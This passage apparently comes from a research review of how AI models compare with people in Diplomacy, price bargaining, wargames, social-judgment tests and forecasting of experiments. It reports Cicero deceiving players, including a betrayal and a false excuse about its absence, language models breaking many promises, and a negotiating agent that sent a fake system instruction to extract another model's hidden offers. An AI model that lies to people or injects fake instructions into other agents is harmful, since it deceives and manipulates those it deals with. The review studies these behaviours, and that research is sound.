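Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent Cicero's normal messages in 60 games, only its messages about game actions in another 60, and messages drawn at random from old games in the last 60.

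The choice of power mattered far more than the kind of message. A copy playing France finished with 2.8 more supply centers than one playing Russia, the median power (95 percent interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best kind of message, which was restricted to game actions, added only 0.2 centers compared with random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). A benefit of almost one center is still possible, and it would be useful in a game where most powers start with three. Copies of Cicero may also have little need to talk, because they plan the same way and can predict one another without messages. People don't plan that way, so the experiment can't rule out that Cicero's messages helped it against them.

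The researchers then recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20, including games against top players. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so its expected share was about 14 wins if everyone was equally good. The result is less one-sided than it sounds, but still unlikely to be luck. Cicero's advantage varied by power. It averaged 7.9 centers as Austria, where people averaged 1.0, but only 4.1 as Italy, where people averaged 3.9.

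This time the players knew that they were facing a program, and they guessed which opponents it controlled. Their F-score, which combines how many of the bots a player found with how many of the accusations were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably recognise Cicero once they know such programs exist. However, roughly two in three opponents were bots, so a player who accused everybody would also have scored about 0.8. People who had played against Cicero before did better than newcomers, which is better evidence that it had a recognisable style.

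To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before each negotiation and took Cicero's planned moves from its internal records. An attempt succeeded if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in the recipient's original plan. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 percent of its attempts to persuade people. People persuaded Cicero in only 8.6 percent of their attempts, and copies of Cicero persuaded it in 7.0 percent.

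These figures depend on software that extracts proposed moves from messages, which was correct in 81 percent of the cases where it detected persuasion. A bigger problem is that the players knew a program was playing. If they ignored suggestions from the player they suspected, a low success rate would reflect distrust of machines as much as weak arguments. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the league, where players assumed they were dealing with people, but nobody has measured this.

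### Honesty and deception

People seem to have lied more readily to Cicero than to each other. Players marked their own messages when they were lying, and they marked about 5.3 percent of the messages they sent to Cicero and 2.0 percent of those they sent to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead report the lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to other people, as 3.7 and 0.6 percent of all the messages people sent. This makes the difference look sixfold, but it doesn't account for people sending more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other.

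People also suspected Cicero more than it seems to have deserved. They judged 14.4 percent of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, recognising only five of the 45 that people told one another. The researchers found broken commitments, meaning moves that a player agreed to but did not make, in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases their software flagged were real, so the rates are rough and the difference between them is uncertain.

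In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed Cicero's league games and judged it much more harshly, calling it "an expert liar." In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to help defend that sea, and told Germany once England believed the promise. In another game, playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When its servers failed for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

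The two accounts are compatible, because a player can break few promises overall and still deceive people when it matters most. They also measure different things. Meta designed Cicero's messages to match its plan at the time, so Cicero could make an honest promise and then break it when the plan changed. That could explain the attack on Russia, but Park and colleagues point out that it can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the invasion with Germany. The design allowed this because the planner supplied only the moves for the current turn. A model that imitated people supplied the intentions for later turns, and people lie in Diplomacy. The filter for contradictions also missed about a third of them.

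Zijlstra's account in *AI Finds A Way* suggests how some of the deception arose without any plan to deceive. Cicero usually stopped writing to a player before attacking them. The language model proposed messages that revealed the attack, and the filter blocked them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero. On the next turn Cicero often apologised, saying it had not seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it had learned this from people, who often write such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it twice on the same player.

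A human player who did this would seem shrewd about trust. In Cicero, the silence came from a calculation about the current turn, and the excuse probably came from imitation. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how a message would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Cicero therefore fits the uneven mixture well, since it could find strong moves through its own planning but learned most of its social skill in conversation from people.

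### General-purpose models without special training

Newer language models can play the full game without being trained for it. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote a program that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. A model that survived to the final year received 25 points plus one for each supply center, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 did best with 41.2 points, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6. Some of the smallest models scored about 30.

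The models played too passively at first, and Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9 percent of the time. A prompt with instructions to play aggressively cut this to 24.1 percent. The same prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games out of ten to nine. A model may therefore score low on the standard test because it lacked information about how the game rewards attack, rather than because it could not plan one.

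Negotiation did not always help. Without it, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but with it, o3 led by only 0.65 points, which could have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument, and a command from a fake administrator had the largest effect. This shows how easily one small model could be fooled, but a person would be unlikely to obey such a command.

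The models also broke between 35 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 percent (Kimi K2) of their promises, according to another model that judged the transcripts. They broke most of their promises to support an ally's units or join an attack, but kept most of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as an emerging sense of which promises are most burdensome to keep. Incompetence could explain much of the pattern too, because staying neutral often requires doing nothing, while a support order has to be exactly right. The game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders.

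In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people negotiate. They took 1,000 negotiations from human games, had three small models write the next reply, and used another model to label eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Magistral, the largest of the three, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which specialises in mathematics and code, was furthest from it, especially in how much it discussed moves and shared information. All three differed from people in how they offered reassurance and personal opinions.

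The researchers then trained the models further on 18,420 human messages from periods in which the sender was gaining territory. This brought their tactics somewhat closer to people's, but the models were scored on their resemblance to people, and none of them played a game. In the human games, players who used each tactic more tended to gain more centers, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Players who are already doing well may also have more to negotiate about, so a model could copy the tactics without gaining anything from them.

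Neither study had a general-purpose model play Diplomacy against people. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a simpler game based on Risk and designed so that negotiation would matter more than calculation. Four players, each with a secret objective, compete for 12 territories and can make private, non-binding deals. When the researchers stopped a model from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 percent.

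Forty students and staff from the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three models. They won 41.5 percent of the games, while an equal share would be 25 percent. A mixture of six models won 22.0 percent from the same starting positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone won 44.6 percent. The difference between Gemini and the people could easily be due to chance, and with so few games, either could be much better than the other. The people knew the rules but had no particular expertise, and none played more than six games, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemini would do against an experienced negotiator.

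People bargained harder than the models. They reached a deal in 83.5 percent of negotiations, compared with 94.0 percent for the mixture of models and 96.0 percent for Gemini. They also promised to send troops to an opponent in about one in 16 deals, while the models did so in more than one in three. People kept 65.4 percent of their agreements and Gemini kept 77.7 percent. The mixture of models kept 70.2 percent, which was not significantly higher than the rate for people.

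Instructions could make the models somewhat less generous. Telling them to demand better terms raised their win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 percent, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 percent. By default they negotiated less effectively than they could, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly for a game with one winner.

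## Bargaining experiments and simulated crises

Negotiators know whether they reached a deal, but they seldom learn how good it was. Suppose a seller will accept $700 or more for a piano and a buyer will pay up to $900. A sale creates a surplus of $200, and the price determines how they divide it. A seller who agrees to $720 may be pleased and never learn that the buyer would have paid $180 more, since the buyer has no reason to say so.

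Experience does little to correct this. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, which reports three studies of price negotiations, found that negotiators consistently underestimate the surplus and therefore overestimate their share of it. This happens because they discover some wrong guesses but not others. For example, if the seller would accept $700 and the buyer would pay up to $900, a seller who thinks the buyer's limit is $1,000 asks for $980, meets a firm refusal and revises the guess. A seller who thinks the limit is $750 asks for $740 and gets it, which seems to confirm the guess. The second seller believes the deal captured $40 of a possible $50, or 80 percent, when it captured $40 of $200, or 20 percent. Even if sellers' guesses are right on average at first, they correct mainly the ones that are too high, so their average guess ends up too low.

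In an experiment, researchers choose both limits and can calculate exactly what share of the surplus each side won.

### Models against people

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. The students were motivated by course credit, personal feedback and a cash lottery, and each pair had up to six rounds of messages. In the first exercise, students tried to sell a property to GPT-5, bargaining only over the price. They reached a deal in 92.1 percent of 89 sessions. In the 68 sessions used for the main analysis, GPT-5 won 60.3 percent of the surplus. The model won significantly more than the students with or without a scaffold that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round.

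However, GPT-5 was always the buyer. If the exercise favors buyers, some of GPT-5's lead came from its role. No pairs of students played the same exercise against each other, so the size of any buyer advantage is unknown.

The second exercise, a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, assigned the roles at random. The students did it as a take-home assignment, right after coaching on this kind of negotiation. They reached a deal in 92.7 percent of 55 sessions. In the 40 sessions analyzed, they won 53.8 percent of the surplus against GPT-5 with its scaffold, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). GPT-5 therefore bargains at about the level of trained students, but the evidence that it bargains better than they do over a price is weaker than the 60–40 split suggests.

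When a deal has several terms, the two sides can also increase the surplus if each concedes what it cares about least. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4 percent of the largest possible surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0 percent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0 percent, or 90.3 percent with the scaffold. Copies of one model may be unusually good at predicting each other, as copies of Cicero probably were, so GPT-5 might not do as well with a human partner.

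In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) used a simpler game with real money. They recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka, two-thirds of them undergraduates. One group of 26 bargained with each other, and the other two groups bargained with GPT-5.4. In each of ten rounds, two players had to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, they made a final offer. Each refusal multiplied the first player's eventual payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. One round, chosen at random, paid 40 yen per point.

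If both players cared only about points, the first player could work backwards from the end. At the final stage, the first player could take all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. To prevent that, the second player would have to offer 60 points at the second stage (60 × 0.6 = 36) and keep 40, worth 16 after one delay. An opening offer of 16 should therefore be enough.

People rarely play this way, and GPT-5.4 didn't either. Of its 260 opening offers, 253 were for exactly 40 points. People offered each other 41.7 points on average and offered the model 38.2. In the standard games against the model, they accepted 86.2 percent of its opening offers, compared with 88.5 percent of one another's. When later stages are included, 98.1 percent of those games ended in agreement, compared with 91.5 percent of games between people.

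An offer of 40 could come from a good prediction of what people will accept or from copying what people usually offer. GPT-5.4's refusals are more informative. It rejected 41 opening offers from people, and in 40 cases its own counteroffer would have left it with fewer points than the offer it had refused. It typically proposed to keep about 42 points, worth about 17 after the delay. People often made such counteroffers too, and economists usually interpret this as giving up points to punish unfairness. GPT-5.4 may have copied the habit, or it may have failed to calculate how many points it would lose to the delay, since the researchers ran it without asking for extra reasoning.

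People also bargained differently when the points GPT-5.4 won could determine another participant's payment. The group bargaining under that condition accepted 97.6 percent of GPT-5.4's opening offers below 50 points, compared with 86.0 percent in the other group that faced the model. A model might therefore get different results when it bargains on behalf of a company or a client.

Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers bargained with models playing suppliers. Most results resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. The models negotiated higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

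### Professional negotiators and how the other side felt

There seems to be no good study that measures professional negotiators against a model. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In two laboratory experiments with business students and one online experiment with professional negotiators, the participants played suppliers and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. The experiments compared a chatbot instructed to be competitive with one instructed to be collaborative, but did not compare either with a human buyer.

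The competitive version got larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner. Suppliers trusted it less, were less satisfied and were less interested in dealing with it again. In a long business relationship, that could cost the buyer more than the discount saved, and a score based on a single deal would not measure that loss.

Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study to argue that trained students perform about as well as professionals. That may be true in exercises like theirs, where both sides receive their payoffs in writing. Professionals may have a larger advantage when they have to find out what a deal is worth or have known the other side for years.

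### Tournaments between models

Many studies test people and models separately instead of having them bargain with each other. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) recruited 216 online workers to trade colored chips for real money in groups of three, then had groups of models play from the same starting positions. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also compared separate groups, and found that people settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended towards $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, whether they were buying or selling. Some models playing sellers revealed their limits early, against their instructions. These comparisons can expose odd behavior, but they can't show who would win if a person faced a model.

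The largest competition between AI negotiators has the same limitation. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for AI negotiators. Each negotiator bargained with all the others over a chair sale, a rental agreement and a job offer. The 2025 preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). All the preprint's negotiators ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions rather than models.

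Negotiators with warm instructions reached more deals and left their opponents more satisfied, but they won less from the deals they reached. Those with dominant instructions won more from theirs. MIT Sloan describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", told to use ruthless tactics, that did poorly because its opponents kept walking away. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for every negotiation by working through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it won.

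Inject+Voss, the entry that won the most value, sent its opponent a message that looked like a system instruction. In it, Inject+Voss asked for a list of three offers, from opening to final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. This gave it information that negotiators normally lack. Few people would fall for this trick, and the other models rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

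A tournament like this ranks models against each other, but the ranking can't show whether any of them bargains as well as a person. When two models divide a fixed surplus, their average share is 50 percent however badly they play. If all the models share a weakness, the one that exploits it best comes first, and a person without that weakness might beat every entrant. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the entries, in 1,550 negotiations so far. Satisfaction ratings from people and from models had a correlation of 0.54, which suggests that some of the findings about warmth carry over to people, but doesn't show that the models bargain as well as people do.

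### Stronger models against weaker ones

Tournaments give better evidence of how models compare with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then negotiated for them without asking them to approve anything. The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

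For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw both sets of results without knowing which model had produced which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well a model negotiated, even when people can compare the outcomes.

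Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* summarizes results from *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of models that buy and sell for consumers. When the seller's model was weaker than the buyer's, the seller made up to 14 percent less profit than when the two models were equally capable. In one case, a model agreed to pay $900 for a phone when the buyer wanted to spend $500.

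The more capable model does not always earn more. In one set of supply negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers using GPT-4o-mini made an average profit of $2,782, even though they sometimes failed to reach a deal or accepted an irrational one. Buyers using the far stronger GPT-5.2 averaged $2,059. But a buyer's profit also depends on how well the seller bargains, so a higher average does not make GPT-4o-mini the better negotiator.

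Practice at bargaining can matter more than general ability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to negotiate by rewarding it based on outcomes. As a buyer facing a GPT-5.4 seller, an opponent not used in its training, the model won 41 percent of the available surplus. GPT-5.4 won only 18 percent as a buyer against the same seller.

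### Knowing what the other side wants without using it

A good negotiator uses knowledge of the other side's priorities to get something in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether models do this. Two copies of a model, each with its own private priorities, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time and warranty. In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. The main tests used Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models write out their reasoning before making an offer, so the researchers could compare the two.

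The models identified the other side's priorities early and accurately in their reasoning, but this did not reliably help them. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. When both had lists, their combined score rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal deal is worth 1.

To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers for each new offer:

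concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

own gain = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ) × Δ

Δ is the change in the offer on one term, as a fraction of that term's possible range. In the first formula, d is +1 if, according to the model's reasoning, the other side wants more of that term, and −1 if the other side wants less. The second formula covers the K terms that rank highest in the model's own preferences, and sign(θ) is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the model's preference.

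Suppose a seller cares most about the price and the down payment, and believes the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery. If the seller cuts the price by 0.2 of its range, it gives something away, with a concession of 0.2 and a gain for itself of −0.1. If it speeds up delivery by 0.3 and raises the price by 0.2, it makes a trade, with a concession of 0.3 and a gain for itself of +0.1. The models often conceded without getting enough in return, and sellers were especially accommodating.

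The final deals depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what the two sides valued. The researchers also had the models state, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

This is some of the clearest evidence of fluent imitation in bargaining, because the models could describe a sensible strategy but did not carry it out. Whether they understood the other side is less clear, since the prompt stated its priorities and the models only had to repeat them. The study also has no human comparison, and people who know the other side's priorities may fail to use that knowledge too. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are well behind the leading models of 2026. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved a near-maximum surplus, which suggests that stronger models may be better at making trades.

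### Simulated crises

Researchers can replay a simulated international crisis to see whether a tougher response would have worked, which is impossible with a real one. But the consequences in a simulation come from the designers' rules or a referee's opinions.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of national security experts and language models in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

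These differences don't show that the models chose worse, because nobody knows which actions would have kept the peace. Agreement with the experts wouldn't show good judgment either, since they may be wrong, as those in Tetlock's study often were. It would also help to know how much two groups of experts differ from each other.

The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion between the players or state a team's decision directly. This finding is closer to evidence of poor judgment. Human teams may also change their minds after a discussion, for good reasons, but the simulated players barely responded to one another, so it is hard to see what reason the discussion could have given them. The models also failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences of the players they were simulating. That is a serious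 problem for replacing human players with models, but it does not show that the models' choices were unwise.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer models in simulated nuclear crises that they could win by gaining territory. The models chose from 30 steps, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each step had a numerical value, but the models saw only descriptions, so that they could not simply optimize the numbers. A final nuclear warning had a value of 950, but unless one side had already used tactical nuclear weapons, the simulation treated it as an ordinary nuclear threat, with a value of 350, when calculating territory.

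The rule reflects the strategist Herman Kahn's idea of a firebreak between conventional and nuclear war. A model that gains territory has therefore succeeded under one theory of how leaders respond to threats. If real leaders respond differently, the same choices could be disastrous, and running more simulated games would not reveal this.

The simulation also distinguishes between threatening nuclear war and starting one. In the car negotiations, the models' words and actions differed because the models failed to act on their own private reasoning. In a nuclear crisis, the difference may be strategic, since a state can gain from threatening an attack it does not intend to carry out.

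## Tests of social judgment, scored by consensus and by behaviour

People who manage staff, negotiate or give advice have to judge what others feel and how they will react. Feedback on these judgments is patchy, because a colleague may hide his irritation and nobody can see how he would have reacted to a different remark. Many researchers therefore mark an answer as right if experts or the public agree with it. Others have compared models' predictions with how people responded.

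### Workplace conflicts and emotions

Employers often use situational judgment tests to choose staff. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave five chatbots a teamwork test with 12 difficult situations. For each situation, the test-taker picks the best and worst of four possible responses. The answer key comes from 109 experts' ratings of how effective each response would be. A pick earns a point if it matches the experts' choice and loses a point if they rated that response at the opposite extreme, so scores run from −24 to 24 and random guessing averages zero. The key was not publicly available, so it probably wasn't in the chatbots' training data.

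Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten attempts. The 276 people in the comparison group averaged 14.2, about the same as the two weakest chatbots, ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9). These people were applying to become pilots, so they had good reason to try hard, and such applicants tend to do better on these tests than the general public. The experts wrote the answer key but did not take the test. An expert scored against the other 108 would probably lose points too, so we can't tell whether 19.4 is better than a typical expert would score.

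The chatbots also shared mistakes. In one situation, none of them picked the best response in any of their 50 attempts, although about 59 percent of the applicants did. When the chatbots rated every response, their ratings correlated at 0.81 to 0.98 with one another but only 0.78 to 0.87 with the experts' ratings.

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81 percent on five tests about emotions, compared with 56 percent for the people in the studies that validated the tests.

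| What the test-taker does | What decides the right answer | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best way to handle an upsetting situation | Experts' judgment | 78 | 52 |
| Name the emotion a situation would cause | A theory of what causes each emotion | 78 | 60 |
| Name a mixture of two emotions | Theory and earlier data on the signs of each emotion | 85 | 67 |
| Manage one's own emotions at work | A list of helpful and harmful ways of thinking | 86 | 56 |
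| Respond to a colleague's emotions | A theory of conflict management | 75 | 45 |

The test in the last row has five ways of handling a conflict, from avoiding it to competing, and each is correct in four of the 20 items. A model that always recommended collaboration would score 20 percent, so a preference for kind-sounding answers can't explain the result. Memory doesn't seem to be the main explanation either, because the models' lead was larger on the fourth test, whose items are under copyright, than on the first three, whose items are online. The models may instead have learned the theories behind the answer keys, since psychologists have written about those theories at length.

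The human scores are a weaker part of the comparison. Many of the original test-takers were students. Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests, two of them shortened, to 467 adults recruited online, who averaged 62 percent. Neither study tested people whose work depends on reading others, such as therapists or mediators.

In both studies, items that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, with a correlation of 0.46 in each. The cause could be shared errors or ambiguous items, as with the medical cases that both physicians and models got wrong.

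### Everyday norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict whether people find a behaviour appropriate in a given place, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. It paired 37 behaviours with 15 places to make 555 combinations, and used ratings from 555 Americans who had each rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each combination and missed by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 people came. Later models did nearly as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 99.5 percent of the people, GPT-5 99.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 98.0 percent.

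However, the model and the people had different tasks. GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own opinions. If half the raters answer 4 and half answer 8, the average is 6 and everyone is two points away from it, even someone who knew exactly how the others would answer. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible for fighting in church but less so for chewing gum on a date. They suggest asking people to predict the average too, which would allow a direct comparison.

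The models again made similar errors, with pairwise correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of hymn books and scripture. All four models were too harsh on mumbling at the cinema, which is the considerate way to talk there, and too lenient on kissing.

Like other scores against people's opinions, these scores are consistent with all three readings of what models can do. A model that only imitates people has an advantage over a person on these tests, because the answer key summarises what many people say and the training text is full of etiquette guides, management handbooks and advice columns. But models don't always do well on tests scored by consensus. They did worse than experienced doctors on script concordance tests in medicine, which also score answers against a panel.

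### Moral advice

Studies of moral advice usually score it by whether readers like it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an experiment by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The advice came from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning."

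The raters were ordinary people recruited online, who might miss a flaw that a philosopher would see. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore added 69 business students and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They chose 20 of Appiah's dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 an example of his writing so that its advice would read like his. People who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's equally useful. When people compared the two side by side without knowing the source, members of the public preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for the ethics experts and 51.3 percent for the students. Only the public's preference was statistically significant, and only 11 experts made this comparison.

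If experts judge the model's advice to be as good as a respected colleague's, that is better evidence than a popular vote, but the test is still scored by consensus. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares the problem with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The analogy is limited because we can prove the answer to a division problem, but we have no agreed way to prove which advice is right for most of Appiah's letters.

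Style may explain some of the approval. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's explanations of why certain acts were wrong above those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to how the model writes. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people could often tell a model's justifications from a human's, though less than 75 percent of the time, and overall they did not agree with one source more than the other.

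Researchers can find some errors in moral advice without knowing the right answer. Someone who thinks an act is right should answer "yes" when asked whether to do it and "no" when asked whether to refrain. A system that leans towards one of those words will contradict itself. PsyPost reports a study that found this yes–no bias in several models but not in people. The models also exaggerated a bias that people do have. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that highly rated advice is not necessarily sound. This is some of the better evidence for fluent imitation, because advice that readers find thoughtful should not depend on how the question is phrased.

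### Predicting the results of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show some participants a message, such as an argument for a policy, and compare their answers with those of participants who did not see it. The difference between the two groups' averages is the treatment effect. A model can try to predict this effect before anyone knows the result, and researchers can then score the prediction against the measured effect instead of a panel's consensus.

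In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how various Americans would answer after seeing each message, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.85.

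The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted online by the time its training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing results from that data. Its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts, which are usually more accurate than individual ones. In a second set of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

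Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found much the same for a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts. The ability therefore seems to have appeared between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

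However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects, which a high correlation does not rule out. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12. The correlation is 1 because each prediction is three times the true effect. But the predictions are wrong by 4.7 points on average, while predicting no effect for every message would be wrong by only 2.3. The model would still help a campaign choose its best message. But if a message had to gain at least 5 points to be worth its cost, the campaign would pay for two messages when none was worth it. Dividing every prediction by three would fix the problem, but finding that divisor requires earlier results, as does correcting overstated medical risks.

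By late 2026, newer models had largely overcome this weakness, at least in economics. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on effects that became public only after their training data ended. The models made their forecasts from the plans that researchers had registered before running the studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. When Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra predicted that one effect would be 1 unit larger than another, a line fitted to the forecasts and results put the actual difference at 0.86 to 0.90 units on average, compared with 0.33 in the made-up example.

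GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much the outcome varies between people), compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicted the average effect in the other papers. Some of that error is unavoidable, because a trial with a limited number of participants measures the true effect imprecisely. Vivalt adjusts for this by subtracting the square of each result's standard error:

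adjusted error = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error)²]

If the standard error is 0.1, even a perfect forecast of the true effect would have an average squared error of 0.01, which the adjustment reduces to zero. On the questions where this adjustment was possible, GPT-6 Astra's adjusted error was 0.0145, about 62 percent lower than the 0.0383 from always predicting zero. The model's ranges were also a fair guide to its likely error, since they were wider for the effects that proved harder to predict.

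This is good evidence of judgment on new cases, with two reservations. The benchmarks are simple rules, which a human expert might beat too. The models' forecasts may also rely partly on the researchers' judgment, because a research plan can include pilot results and reflects what the researchers think is worth testing. Forecasts were more accurate for longer plans. Reading a plan gives a model some of the advantage a forecaster gets from seeing a market price, although a plan seldom reveals the answer as directly.

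Older results on economics are harder to interpret. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested models on experiments run in real-world settings. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 picked the right outcome for about 78 percent of 319 experiments but did worse on those about gender or set outside the West. These experiments had already been published, so the model may have read about some of them.

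### Simulated people who are too alike

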